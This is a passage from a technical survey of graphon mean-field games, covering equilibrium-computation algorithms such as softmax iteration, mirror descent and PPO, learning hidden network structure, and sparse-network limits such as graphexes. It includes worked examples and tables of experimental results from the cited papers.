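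Their measure of asymmetry, α, is too strict for most networks because it compares agents under the least favourable arrangement of the population. In the epidemic game on a coin-flip graph, suppose half the agents are infected. An agent normally has an infected mass of about 0.25 around it, but if the infected half were exactly its neighbours, the mass would be 0.5. This would raise its chance of infection from 0.2 to 0.4, so α is at least about 0.4 for every N. A graphon theorem can ignore this arrangement for most agents, because the infected half cannot match nearly all of their neighbourhoods at once.

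## How are equilibria computed, and what have the experiments found?

We could solve the three-step epidemic by hand because a few cut-offs defined its policies. The full game has 50 steps, and each label may need a different policy at each step. Algorithms must first reduce the continuum of labels to a finite number. They then repeat the same two calculations, working backwards in time to find best responses and forwards to find the population flow.

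### The basic algorithm

Cui and Koeppl divide the labels into M classes of equal width and choose one label αₘ to represent each class. All agents in a class have the same policy and state distribution.

1. Start with the policy that picks every action with equal probability, and compute the flow it generates.
2. For each class m and time t, compute the neighbourhood state distribution (1/M) Σₙ W(αₘ, αₙ) μₜⁿ, where μₜⁿ is the state distribution of class n.
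3. Solve the Bellman equation backwards for each class, which gives a new policy for that class.
4. Run the forward equation from μ₀ with the new policies to get a new flow.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the flow no longer changes.

No step involves random draws, because the flow consists of probabilities. In the epidemic with 100 classes, the flow is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each class, time and state. Cui and Koeppl's runs took about a day on one processor core for 250 rounds of the epidemic game or 50 rounds of the investment game. The running time does not depend on N, because the same solution applies to every large population.

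For a graphon made of blocks, one class per block gives the exact limit game. For other graphons, the classes introduce an error, but Cui and Koeppl prove that for any ε and p, a solution of this algorithm is an (ε, p)-equilibrium of the finite game if there are enough classes and agents. A few classes may be enough. In the three-step epidemic on the uniform attachment graphon, ten classes would put the cut-off at 0.5 instead of 0.504, which would give 0.4% of the population the wrong policy. In the 50-step version, Cui and Koeppl's solutions looked much the same with 10, 30 and 50 classes.

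### Why the iteration can oscillate

The algorithm converges if each round is a contraction. But with finitely many actions, the best response can change abruptly, and the iteration may then alternate forever, as it does in the original road game.

Cui and Koeppl remove the jump with a softmax policy,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/η) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/η),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and η > 0 is called the temperature. Better actions get higher probabilities, but no action gets probability zero. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly a best response.

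In the road game, if a share x of the agents take A, A's payoff exceeds B's by 1.5 − 2x. The softmax policy sends a share 1/(1 + exp(−(1.5 − 2x)/η)) to A in the next round. This share changes by at most 1/(2η) times the change in x, so the iteration is a contraction whenever η is above ½. The table shows the results at different temperatures η. Its last column gives the exploitability, the average amount agents could gain by switching to a best response while the flow stays fixed.

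| Temperature η | Share on A at the fixed point | Does the iteration reach it? | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | Yes | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes, slowly | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | No, it alternates between under 1% and nearly 100% | 0.03 |
| 0 (best response) | 0.75 | No, it alternates between 0% and 100% | 0 |

A lower temperature brings the fixed point closer to the equilibrium but makes it harder to reach. Cui and Koeppl prove that their algorithm converges if the temperature is high enough. In their experiments, they tried many temperatures and kept the lowest one at which the exploitability stopped fluctuating. For the epidemic, that temperature was 0.101 on the uniform attachment and constant graphons and 0.3 on the ranked attachment graphon. For the investment game, the algorithm converged with plain best responses on the two attachment graphons but needed a temperature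 of 0.05 on the constant one.

These temperatures visibly bias the softmax policy. Infected agents should never distance, but they do so 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.101 and 16% of the time at 0.3.

A closely related method changes the game by adding −λ log π(a | s) to the reward. This bonus favours unpredictable policies, and λ acts as the temperature. In *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) state that an equilibrium of the regularised game has an exploitability of at most λH log|A| in the original game, where H is the number of steps and |A| the number of actions. For two actions and 50 steps, the bound is about 35λ. More computing time does not reduce the bias from regularisation, and they say that removing it is an unsolved problem even for ordinary mean-field games.

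Another remedy is fictitious play, in which agents respond to the average of all past flows instead of the latest one. In the road game, the average share on A after n rounds is within about 1/n of three quarters, although the agents still all choose the same road in each response. Cui and Koeppl note that fictitious play also needs extra assumptions to guarantee convergence.

Exploitability has a convenient formula, which follows from an identity that Guo and Laurière prove for decision problems. For one label it equals

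Σ dₜ(s, a) · [Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a)],

where the sum runs over times, states and actions, and dₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t. The bracket is the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. At η = 0.5 in the road game, 38% of the agents take B and lose 0.25 each, which gives the 0.10 in the table. Guo and Laurière build optimisation algorithms for ordinary mean-field games on the duality behind this identity, as an alternative to fixed-point iteration. One of their applications is finding several equilibria of the same game.

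### Mirror descent when agents avoid crowds

Best responses overshoot because everybody switches at once. Mirror descent shifts only part of the probability in each round. In an earlier paper by the same group, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games*, use the update

new π(a | s) ∝ (old π(a | s))^(1 − λκ) · exp(κ·Q(s, a)),

where κ is the step size and λ again the weight of the regularisation. Q now measures how well each action does if the agent then continues with its current policy, so the algorithm never has to solve for a best response. After each update it mixes in a little of the uniform policy, so that no action dies out.

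Without regularisation and with κ = 1, the share of agents on road A goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, and converges to 0.75. At an even split, the reward on A is 0.5 higher than on B, so some agents move to A. As A fills up, the difference shrinks and so do the steps.

The proof relies on monotonicity, the condition that agents avoid crowds. Write J(π, μ) for the average reward of policy profile π against flow μ. Let (π*, μ*) be the equilibrium, and let π be any other profile, with flow μ. Monotonicity implies

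J(π, μ) + J(π*, μ*) ≤ J(π*, μ) + J(π, μ*).

Since π* is optimal against μ*, J(π*, μ*) is at least J(π, μ*). Therefore J(π*, μ) is at least J(π, μ), which means the equilibrium policies do at least as well as the current ones against the current flow. For example, when 60% of the agents are on A, the equilibrium mixture earns 0.325 and the current one earns 0.28. Moving towards actions that do well against the current flow therefore also moves the policies, on average, towards the equilibrium.

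Zhang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average policy is within order (log T)²/√T of the equilibrium of the regularised game. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Earlier convergence results for monotone graphon games treated time as continuous and gave no rate. If the algorithm has to estimate Q from N sampled agents over K episodes per round, the error has two more terms, of order 1/√K and 1/N up to logarithms. Reaching an error of ε then takes about ε⁻⁴ episodes in total, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many episodes.

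The theorem requires that neighbours affect only rewards, so it does not cover the epidemic game. It also requires strict monotonicity, and a dislike of crowds does not guarantee monotonicity on a network, as we saw with the chessboard.

The experiments use the Beach Bar problem, in which agents want to be near a bar but away from crowds. On both a block graphon and a smooth one, the algorithm reached lower exploitability with ten sampled agents than with five, and with 300 episodes than with 100. An earlier version of mirror descent, designed for games without regularisation, first improved and then got worse. That version gives full weight to all past Q-values, whereas the algorithm tested here gradually discounts them through the exponent 1 − λκ. Ignoring the network structure by replacing the true graphon with a constant one led to large errors in this problem.

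### Reinforcement learning with the label as an input

Backward induction needs known transition probabilities and a manageable list of states. If the state is continuous, or if the modeller has only a simulator, the modeller can use reinforcement learning instead. Cui and Koeppl use the reformulation that treats an agent's label as a fixed part of its state. A single neural network takes an agent's state, its label and the time, and outputs the probability of each action.

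They train this network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes a policy in small steps to favour actions that did better than expected. The flow stays fixed during training, so the learner faces an ordinary decision problem. They then estimate the new flow from five simulations of 200 agents with random labels, and train again.

PPO gave nearly the same behaviour as the class method in the investment game. It could not solve the epidemic game, because solving that game requires a softmax over Q-values and PPO does not learn a Q-function. Cui and Koeppl suggest methods that do learn one, or that reward unpredictable policies, but do not test them. They also leave a convergence proof for this approach to future work.

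### What the first experiments found

Cui and Koeppl tested both games over 50 steps, with about 100 classes and the uniform attachment, ranked attachment and constant graphons. In the epidemic game, better-connected agents took more precautions but were still infected more often, so their caution only partly offset their exposure. On the uniform attachment graphon, agents with labels near 1 took no precautions because they have almost no contacts. On the ranked attachment graphon, where even agents with label 1 have a degree of ½, all agents took some precautions.

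In the investment game, a firm's attempt to improve on quality x succeeds with probability (9 − x)/10. Firms invested until they reached a certain quality and then stopped. Better-connected firms stopped earlier, because they compete with more products and earn less from each improvement.

The PPO policy for the investment game had an exploitability of about 2, compared with more than 30 for the uniformly random policy. One investment costs 2, so the average firm could still gain about the cost of one investment over the whole game by changing its policy. These figures are for the limit game, so they show that the algorithm found an approximate graphon equilibrium but not how that equilibrium performs on an actual graph.

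Cui and Koeppl also tested the finite game. They sampled five sequences of random graphs from each graphon and gave every agent the policy of the nearest class. They played the game 10,000 times at each population size up to N = 100 and compared each agent's average return with the limit prediction for its label. The largest gap over all agents shrank as N grew, though unevenly because the graphs were random. This is encouraging because the result covers every agent, whereas the approximation theorem allows large gaps for a few.

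The test does not check whether anyone could gain by deviating. If everyone in the epidemic followed the policy of never distancing, finite and limit returns would also converge, although many agents would do better by distancing. The proof of the approximation theorem compares the finite and limit games twice, once for the copied policy and once for the deviation, but the experiment makes only the first comparison. Cui and Koeppl left out deviations because the best one is hard to compute in the finite game.

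A direct check is possible for very small populations. Ten agents in the epidemic game have 1,024 joint states. With nine policies fixed, backward induction over these states gives the most the tenth agent could earn if it saw every agent's state. No Markovian deviation can earn more, so this would give an upper limit on the agent's gain from deviating. Repeating the calculation for populations of, say, four to twelve agents would show how quickly the gain falls.

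Cui and Koeppl also tried to learn the finite game directly with multi-agent PPO, in which all agents learn at the same time. It did not converge, which they attribute to each agent's environment changing as the others learn. This is weak evidence against such methods, because the experiment dates from 2021 and they describe it as a straightforward application, with the same settings as in their PPO runs and a new random graph in every episode. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared graphon methods with each other and with ordinary mean-field methods, so their results do not settle whether a well-tuned multi-agent learner could compete.

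### Finding the graphon and the labels

To use an equilibrium on a real network, an analyst has to know the graphon and every agent's label. Cui and Koeppl knew both because they sampled their graphs from known graphons. Mistakes can give agents the wrong policies, as we saw when numbering the agents in reverse gave the best-connected agents the policies of the worst-connected.

If the analyst can see the graph and knows the graphon, an agent's degree may reveal its label. On the uniform attachment graphon, an agent with label α has expected degree (1 − α²)/2. An agent with 3,750 links in a population of 10,000 has degree 0.375, so its label is about 0.5. Because links are random, the degree typically differs from its expected value by about 0.005, which shifts the estimated label by about 0.01.

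Degrees can't distinguish between kinds of agents that have equally many links. In the chessboard graph, for example, every agent is linked to half the population, so only the pattern of links separates the odd agents from the even ones. Zhang and colleagues list several general statistical estimators that recover the graphon from such patterns, and note that they often require heavy computation.

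### Learning when nobody sees the links

Zhang and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the graph is hidden. A central planner can run a simulator of the limit game but sees only the states, actions and rewards of N sampled agents over L episodes. These data still contain information about the graph. If, for example, agents near label 0.1 catch the disease more often in episodes where agents near label 0.3 are infected, but not in episodes where agents near 0.9 are, then W(0.1, 0.3) must be larger than W(0.1, 0.9).

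The method turns this idea into a regression. For any candidate graphon W, it estimates the neighbourhood state distribution of agent i as

(1/(N − 1)) Σ W(αᵢ, αⱼ) δ[Xʲ],

with the sum over all other sampled agents j. It uses this estimate to predict i's next state and reward, and chooses the graphon, the transition function and the reward function that together give the smallest squared error. Even with the right graphon the estimate contains errors, because N agents stand in for a continuum and one observed state stands in for each agent's state distribution.

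The difficulty depends on what the planner knows about the agents' labels. If the labels are known and evenly spaced, the excess prediction error is of order 1/(NL) + 1/√N. If they are known and random, it is of order 1/√N. If the labels are evenly spaced but the planner does not know which agent has which, the method must also search all N! possible assignments, which is 5,040 for seven agents and about 87 billion for fourteen. The error is then roughly of order 1/N + √(N/L), so the planner needs many more episodes than agents. The planner can recover the graphon only up to a relabelling, which is enough because relabelling the agents along with the graphon leaves the game unchanged.

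To find an equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues combine this estimator with an algorithm called GMFG-PPO. Each round takes one mirror-descent step for the policies, then moves the flow only slightly towards the one the current policies generate, so the policies can adapt before the flow changes much. With exact estimates, the distance to the regularised equilibrium after T rounds is of order T^(−⅓) up to logarithms, compared with T^(−⅕) for an earlier algorithm by Xie and colleagues for ordinary mean-field games. The result allows neighbours to affect transitions but requires the contraction condition, which holds if λ is large enough, and a large λ also makes the bias large.

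The table gives the amount of data, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that guarantees a distance of at most ε. In all three cases the number of rounds grows like ε⁻³, and each round needs new data.

| What the planner knows about the labels | Sampled agents | Episodes per round | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, evenly spaced | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times as many of both |
| Known, random | ε⁻⁸ | One is enough | 256 times as many agents |
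| Unknown, evenly spaced | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻¹² | 16 times as many agents, 4,096 times as many episodes |

The last row also assumes that the planner can tell, for any agent in the population, which sampled agent is closest to it in the graphon. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a robot swarm, where robots that are physically close probably have similar labels. It is less plausible for an online social network.

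These are worst-case guarantees, and the experiments needed far less data. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the epidemic and investment games, with the epidemic's rewards multiplied by five. They sampled 7 or 14 agents with known labels and ran 125 or 500 episodes for the epidemic and 25 or 100 for investment. In both games, their method had lower exploitability than Cui and Koeppl's model-free approach with the same number of agents and episodes. It also beat methods that assume a constant graphon, although those methods knew the true rewards and transition probabilities. More agents and more episodes both reduced exploitability.

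The experiments tested an easier problem than the one in the theorems. The planner was given the general form of each graphon, reward and transition function and had to estimate only a few parameters. To save time, the algorithm estimated the model once at the start instead of in every round. The experiments therefore mainly show that even a rough estimate of the network can be much better than ignoring it, at least when a few parameters describe the network well.

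### Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The methods so far assume finitely many actions. Plank and Zhang (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games*, present what they believe is the first learning algorithm for graphon games in continuous time. An agent's state is a vector of real numbers whose rate of change depends linearly on the state, the action and the weighted average z of the neighbours' states, plus random noise. The quadratic cost typically penalises large actions and distance between the agent's state and some multiple of z.

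In such games the best policy is a straight-line function of the agent's own state, with the same slope for everybody. A one-step example shows why. An agent in state x chooses a number u, moves to x + u, and pays (x + u − z)² + u². The cost is lowest at

u = −x/2 + z/2.

The slope −½ is the same for all agents, and only the intercept z/2 depends on the neighbourhood. With 100 classes of agents, an algorithm therefore has to learn one slope and 100 intercepts instead of 100 of each. In the full game, the slope and the intercepts change over time.

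Plank and Zhang's algorithm has two loops. The inner loop keeps z fixed and improves the policies by gradient descent, first the common slope and then the intercepts. The outer loop recomputes z from the new policies. They prove that the inner loop converges to the best response at a linear rate, so each step reduces the error by at least a constant factor. The whole algorithm converges to the equilibrium under a contraction condition.

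This condition is easier to meet here than in the road game, because the best action changes smoothly with z. In the one-step example, suppose the agents' states average 1 at every label, the graphon is ½ everywhere, and z is the weighted average of the new states. The new states average (1 + z)/2, so the next value of z is (1 + z)/4. If we start at 0, the outer loop gives 0.25, 0.313, 0.328 and 0.332, approaching ⅓. Each round divides the error by four, so the loop converges without a softmax.

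In numerical experiments, the algorithm converged at a linear rate on several graphons, at different noise levels and with different intervals between actions, even when it estimated the gradients from observed data. But its outer loop still relies on calculating z exactly, which requires the graphon. The restriction to linear dynamics and quadratic costs also excludes the epidemic, where the chance of infection depends on the product of two agents' states.

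### Traders who sell at the same time

Amini and colleagues computed equilibria for the liquidation game described earlier. Each trader starts with an inventory between 5 and 7 and has 50 steps to sell it. Trading fast is expensive, and any inventory left at the end carries a large penalty.

The algorithm for the trading game is again a fixed-point iteration over classes, with 50 labels. It keeps updates small by damping them instead of using softmax policies, and stops when the aggregate changes by less than 0.00001 on average. On the complete graph, all traders behave alike and face an aggregate of about −2.5 for most of the game. When a fifth of the traders form a hub, the population splits into two groups with different policies and final inventories, although all traders start from the same distribution.

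A third graphon, min(α, β)·(1 − max(α, β)), gives label α a degree of α(1 − α)/2, so traders in the middle have the most links and those at the two ends have none. As expected, traders at equal distances from the middle behaved identically, and those at the ends faced almost no pressure from others. In a second experiment, initial inventories ranged from about −9 at label 0 to 9 at label 1. Traders who owed shares bought and the others sold, and the patterns of the two networks remained visible.

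These numbers deserve some caution because, with the published parameters, a trader's inventory can change by at most 0.1 per step. It is certain to fall by that amount once the selling rate reaches 2.5, so selling faster would only increase the trader's costs. The aggregate of −2.5 on the complete graph therefore probably reflects the grid rather than the economics of the game. The same limit prevents a trader who starts with 6 units from getting below 1 in 50 steps.

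Amini and colleagues present the results as illustrations and point out that some of their theoretical conditions do not hold in these computations. For example, the hub graphon has jumps, which their existence theorem excludes. The iteration can still find a solution in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

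## What happens when most agents have few neighbours?

If everyone in a population of a million has 150 contacts, the graphon is close to W = 0, and agents in the limit game do not interact. A more useful limit depends on how the number of neighbours grows with the population size N. If it grows without bound, however slowly, averaging still works once the links are given larger weights. If it stays bounded, each agent's neighbourhood remains random however large the population is, and the limit must include that randomness.

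### Degrees that grow more slowly than the population

In an Erdős–Rényi graph with N agents and a link probability p that shrinks as N grows, the average degree is about Np. Dividing each neighbourhood sum by Np instead of N in effect gives every link a weight of 1/p. Lacker and Soret note that these reweighted graphs converge in cut norm to the constant graphon 1 whenever Np goes to infinity. The limit game is then the ordinary mean-field game.

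The convergence can be slow. With a million agents and p = 0.0001, a typical agent has 100 neighbours. If half the population is infected, about 50 of those neighbours are infected, give or take 7, so the infected mass is 0.5 with a typical error of 0.07. Reducing this error to 0.007 requires 10,000 neighbours per agent. A larger population does not reduce it unless each agent also has more neighbours.

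Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A Case Study on Stochastic Games on Large Graphs*, work out how many neighbours are enough in one game. Each player starts at 0 on a line and chooses a speed, while random noise of strength σ also moves the player. Each player's penalty builds up at a rate of half its squared speed. At the final time T, the penalty increases by c/2 times the squared distance between the player and the average position of its neighbours, so players want to end up near their neighbours.

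The ordinary mean-field policy is to move back towards 0 at speed c·x/(1 + c(T − t)), where x is the player's position. If everyone uses it, a player with d neighbours can reduce its expected cost by at most

σ² · cT/(1 + cT) · √(cT(2 + cT)/d),

even if it can see everyone's position. With σ = c = T = 1, this bound is about 0.87/√d, compared with an expected cost of about 0.35. It is 0.0087 for 10,000 neighbours and 0.087 for a hundred. For four neighbours it is 0.43, which is more than the player's whole expected cost, so the bound tells us nothing.

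The bound depends on each player's own degree, so how dense the graph must be depends on whether the guarantee has to cover every player. On a random graph, the smallest degree goes to infinity if the average degree stays above c log N for some fixed c > 1. For a million players, log N is about 14. With an average degree of 20, probably nobody has fewer than two neighbours, while with an average of 10, about 500 players have at most one. If only the average gain from deviating has to vanish, it is enough that the average degree goes to infinity, however slowly.

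### Power-law networks

Many real networks have a few members with far more links than the rest. In *Learning Sparse Graphon Mean Field Games*, Fabian and colleagues compare a Facebook network with 3,892 vertices and about 17,500 links with a random graph of the same size. Vertices in both have 9 links on average. Some vertices in the Facebook network have very many links, while every vertex in the random graph has fewer than 30.

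A bounded graphon cannot reproduce this pattern in a sparse network, because it limits every degree to a fixed multiple of the average. Fabian and colleagues therefore use Lᵖ graphons, which may be unbounded as long as the integral of |W|ᵖ is finite for some p ≥ 1. Their main example is

W(α, β) = (1 − θ)²(αβ)^(−θ),

with θ between 0 and 1. To sample a sparse graph, they link agents with labels α and β with probability ρ·W(α, β), or 1 if that is smaller, where ρ sets the overall density.

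When θ = ½, an agent with label α has 1/(2√α) times the average degree, so an agent with label 0.0001 has 50 times the average and one with label 1 has half the average. About 0.25% of agents have more than ten times the average. In a population of a million with an average degree of 100, the agent with label 0.0001 has about 5,000 neighbours.

The limit game has the same equations as before, with this W in place of the bounded graphon. Fabian and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that its policies form an (ε, p)-equilibrium of a large enough finite game. They also speed up learning by adapting mirror descent to these games.

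The theory still requires the average degree to go to infinity. In the example, even the least connected agents have half the average degree, so their number of neighbours also goes to infinity. The theory excludes networks whose average degree stays bounded, as well as some sparse networks whose rescaled graphs have no limit of this kind.

### About log N neighbours

*Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with Hybrid Local-Global Interactions on Manifolds* (Zhang, 2026) combines short and long links. The nodes lie on a smooth closed surface, such as a sphere, and each holds a cluster of agents. Each cluster interacts with nearby clusters and with others drawn at random, with a probability density K(α, β) that depends on the two locations. Its agents respond to the average state of the randomly drawn clusters. In an epidemic, the local links could represent contact between adjacent towns and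 the random ones travel between cities.

In the sparse version, each cluster draws on the order of log N others at random, where N is now the number of clusters. The limit has a diffusion term for the local links and an integral against K for the random ones. Zhang proves that this limit has a Nash equilibrium. With high probability, the distance between the clusters' average states and the limit is at most of order (log N)^(−½) throughout the game.

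We would expect this rate from averaging over log N random draws, but it is extremely slow. For a million clusters, (log N)^(−½) is 0.27, and halving that requires 10²⁴ clusters. If the number of draws per cluster is instead proportional to N, the error falls like a power of N. Both results take the population of every cluster to infinity first, so they do not apply to networks with one agent per vertex. They also bound only the errors in the states, not how much an agent could gain by deviating.

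### Why averaging fails with three neighbours

Suppose every agent has three neighbours, half the agents start infected, and agents respond to the normalised neighbourhood state distribution. The initial infected share among an agent's neighbours can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, with probabilities ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛. The standard deviation of this share is 0.29, regardless of population size.

This matters when agents respond non-linearly. For example, agents with three neighbours might each believe a rumour once at least 60% of those neighbours do. If half the population believes it, the averaged model predicts that nobody is convinced, but half the agents have two or three believing neighbours and are convinced.

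Even with a linear response, neighbours' states become correlated. In Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, if nobody distances, 60% of the population is infected after one step on a large graph without short cycles. Each neighbour of an infected agent is then infected with probability 0.65, compared with 0.52 for each neighbour of a susceptible agent. New infections are therefore rarer than the averaged model predicts, and after two steps 64.7% of the population is infected instead of 67.2%.

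Agents can also gain from watching their neighbours. In the two-step epidemic, a susceptible agent that socialises at time 0 incurs an average cost of 0.8, which is 1.6 times the average infected share of its neighbours. Distancing costs 0.5, so an agent that cannot see its neighbours distances. An agent that sees that all three neighbours are healthy can socialise at no cost. This happens one time in eight, so watching lowers the average cost by 0.0625, for any N.

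Finally, each agent makes up a third of each neighbour's neighbourhood. When an agent becomes infected, each susceptible neighbour's chance of infection rises by 0.27, so the agent can no longer treat its neighbours' behaviour as independent of its own.

### An exact solution when every vertex looks the same

Lacker and Soret solve their game exactly on transitive graphs, which look the same from every vertex. Examples are the complete graph, the ring, and a grid that wraps around at the edges.

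In their equilibrium, each player anticipates that its neighbours will try to stay close to their own neighbours, who will do the same, and so on. Their formula implies that each player moves towards a weighted average of everyone's positions. Its own position has weight 1/(1 + f), and the average position at the end of a random walk of k steps has weight fᵏ/(1 + f)ᵏ⁺¹, where f falls to 0 as the final time approaches. On a large ring with c = T = 1, f starts at 0.87, which gives weights of 0.53 for the player itself, 0.25 for its two neighbours together and 0.12 for walks of two steps.

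The graph affects f only through the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix divided by the degree. If the distribution of these eigenvalues converges as the graph grows, each player's position has a normal distribution in the limit, with a variance that the eigenvalues determine. The ordinary mean-field limit is the case where the eigenvalue distribution concentrates at 0, and Lacker and Soret prove that this happens exactly when the degree d goes to infinity. The variance and average cost then differ from their mean-field values by at most order 1/d.

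On a ring, the eigenvalues stay spread between −1 and 1. The table compares the two limits for σ = c = T = 1.

| | Ring | Degree going to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a player's final position | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average cost | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The variance is always lowest in the dense limit. On higher-dimensional grids, where players have more neighbours, the variance is closer to its dense-limit value.

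The distribution of the whole population is still predictable on a ring, because distant players hardly affect each other. For these parameters, Lacker and Soret's bound on the covariance between two players is 0.023 at a distance of ten steps and 0.00004 at twenty. Two randomly chosen players on a large ring are almost certainly much further apart than that. Typical players are nearly independent on sparse graphs because most players are far apart, and on dense graphs because each link is weak.

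The exact solution depends on symmetry. A random graph in which every vertex has three neighbours looks much the same around most vertices, but it is almost never transitive, so the theorem does not cover it.

### A connected core and a sparse periphery

In many real networks, most members have few links, but those links lead to well-connected members. In *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs*, Fabian and colleagues use this structure to combine averages with small neighbourhoods.

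They replace the graphon with a graphex, here a symmetric function W with values from 0 to 1 whose labels run from 0 to infinity and whose integral is finite. The longer range comes from giving each agent in a graph with N agents and E links an interval of length 1/√(2E) instead of 1/N. The step function then always has total weight 1, so it cannot shrink to zero. With a million agents and five million links, the labels run from 0 to about 316. In a sparse sequence of graphs, this range grows without bound.

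The synthetic experiments use

W(α, β) = (1 + α)^(−2)·(1 + β)^(−2).

A parameter ν controls the size of the sampled graph. An agent with label α has ν/(1 + α)² neighbours on average, and the sampling discards agents with none. For ν = 750, an agent with label 0 averages 750 neighbours and one with label 9 averages 7.5. In the limit, half of all agents have exactly one neighbour and 80% have at most eight, but on average, 90% of an agent's links lead to agents with labels below 9.

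The limit game treats the two groups differently.

- **The core** contains all labels up to a cut-off α*. Degrees there go to infinity as ν grows, so each core agent faces a deterministic average over the rest of the core. This is a graphon game, and Cui and Koeppl's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.
- **The periphery** contains agents with a fixed number of neighbours k. Their neighbourhoods stay random, so the model computes the probability of each combination of neighbours' states. Each value of k has its own policy, which still uses only the time and the agent's own state.

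The periphery does not affect the core in the limit, because the share of a core agent's links that lead outside the core becomes negligible as α* grows. This removes the strategic difficulty of small neighbourhoods. An agent with two neighbours depends heavily on them but has almost no influence on them if each has 500 neighbours.

Fabian and colleagues prove that the limit policies form an (ε, p)-equilibrium within the core, and also within the periphery, if ν and α* are large enough. The core needs a separate guarantee because it is a small part of the population, and a single guarantee could have exempted all of it. The theorems assume that the stretched graphs converge in cut norm, that the rewards, transitions and graphex are Lipschitz, and that the policies have finitely many jumps. As in Cui and Koeppl's theorem, only Markovian deviations are considered. Agents with intermediate degrees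 belong to neither group, but their share of the population and their influence vanish in the limit.

### The algorithm and its tests

The algorithm first uses mirror descent to find the core equilibrium. It then solves one ordinary decision problem by backward induction for each degree k, up to 6 or 8 depending on the game. Agents with more neighbours use the core policy.

The graphexes in the experiments are products of a function of α and the same function of β. Since each agent's neighbourhood average is normalised by its own degree, the factor for its own label cancels, and all core agents face the same average. Core agents therefore play an ordinary mean-field game, and an agent's policy depends on its label only through its degree.

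Fabian and colleagues tested three games: an epidemic in which people can catch the disease again, one in which they become immune, and the spread of a rumour. In the first, a susceptible agent who takes no precautions becomes infected with probability

0.2 × (infected share of neighbours) × (2/(1 + e^(−k/2)) − 1).

The last factor is 0.24 for one neighbour, 0.46 for two and 0.96 for eight, so people with few contacts are safer even if the same share of their contacts is infected. On synthetic graphs, the gap between predicted and simulated state distributions shrank as the graphs grew from about 40 to 26,750 agents.

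They then used eight real networks, with between 47,000 and 2.3 million members, and estimated the graphex parameter for each. In the model, this parameter is also the expected share of members with exactly one neighbour. The table gives the average error in the predicted state distribution, in percent, first for the earlier Lᵖ method and then for the graphex method. In a game with two states, an error of 5% means that the predicted share in each state is off by five percentage points on average.

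| Network | Expected share with one neighbour | Epidemic without immunity | Epidemic with immunity | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosper | 0.06 | 2.7 → 0.5 | 5.4 → 2.1 | 2.8 → 1.6 |
| Dogster | 0.07 | 4.3 → 2.8 | 8.8 → 4.9 | 4.3 → 1.9 |
| Livemocha | 0.08 | 4.5 → 2.6 | 8.6 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Pokec | 0.11 | 6.3 → 2.1 | 11.5 → 4.9 | 5.7 → 2.2 |
| Facebook | 0.25 | 16.2 → 2.9 | 28.9 → 13.6 | 13.0 → 5.0 |
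| Brightkite | 0.38 | 17.1 → 1.4 | 32.3 → 10.9 | 14.7 → 3.4 |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 16.9 → 3.6 | 35.5 → 8.6 | 15.8 → 2.2 |
| Hyves | 0.59 | 21.9 → 5.1 | 39.9 → 10.1 | 17.5 → 2.6 |

The graphex method was more accurate in all 24 cases. Its advantage was largest on the last four networks, where many members have only one neighbour. The Lᵖ method treats every member as having infinitely many neighbours, which overstates the infection risk of someone with one neighbour about fourfold.

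The worst results are for the epidemic with immunity on Facebook, Brightkite and Hyves. Fabian and colleagues suggest that the first two networks may be too small for the limit to be accurate, and that the type of graphex used may not suit Hyves. The poor results may also be because these three networks have the fewest links per member, between four and eight on average, compared with 20 to 74 on the others. Members with few links may then often be linked to one another, and the model leaves out those links.

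The tests cover random neighbourhoods less fully than the theory does. The code draws the neighbours' states afresh from the core distribution at every step, so it does not capture that a susceptible agent's neighbours are infected less often than average. The infection probabilities and rewards in all three games are also linear in the neighbourhood distribution, so the randomness averages out when the algorithm computes a policy, and k matters only through factors like the one in the formula above. A game with a threshold would be a harder test. As in Cui and Koeppl's experiments, the comparison does not check whether any agent could gain by deviating.

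### Limits built from small neighbourhoods

If there is no highly connected core, the limit has to describe the neighbourhoods themselves. Local weak convergence does this using the part of the graph within r steps of a randomly chosen vertex, called the root. A sequence of graphs converges if, for every r, the probability of each possible shape of this part converges. Large rings converge to an infinite line. Large random graphs where every vertex has three neighbours converge to an infinite tree where every vertex has three neighbours, because short cycles become rare.

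Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) prove in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* that equilibria converge along such sequences. Their players choose from a continuous range of actions and have strongly concave payoffs, and a contraction condition limits how strongly each player responds to its neighbours. The game may be static or dynamic, and players may differ. The equilibrium is unique even with infinitely many players.

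For example, let players on an infinite line choose an effort a and receive ba + ½za − ½a², where z is the average effort of the two neighbours. The best response is b + ½z. If b rises by 1 for one player, that player's effort rises by 1.15, each neighbour's by 0.31, and each player's five steps away by 0.0016.

This decay makes local computation possible. If players start from any guess and repeatedly choose best responses, each round halves the largest error and uses information from one step further away. After ten rounds, a player has used only the part of the graph within ten steps, and the error is less than a thousandth of its initial size. Neuman and Tuschmann prove in general that solving games truncated to a given radius around each player gives an ε-Nash equilibrium of the whole game, with ε falling exponentially with the radius. *On the unimportance of distant players in sparse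 stochastic differential network games* (2026) studies the influence of distant players in continuous-time games where the number of neighbours stays bounded.

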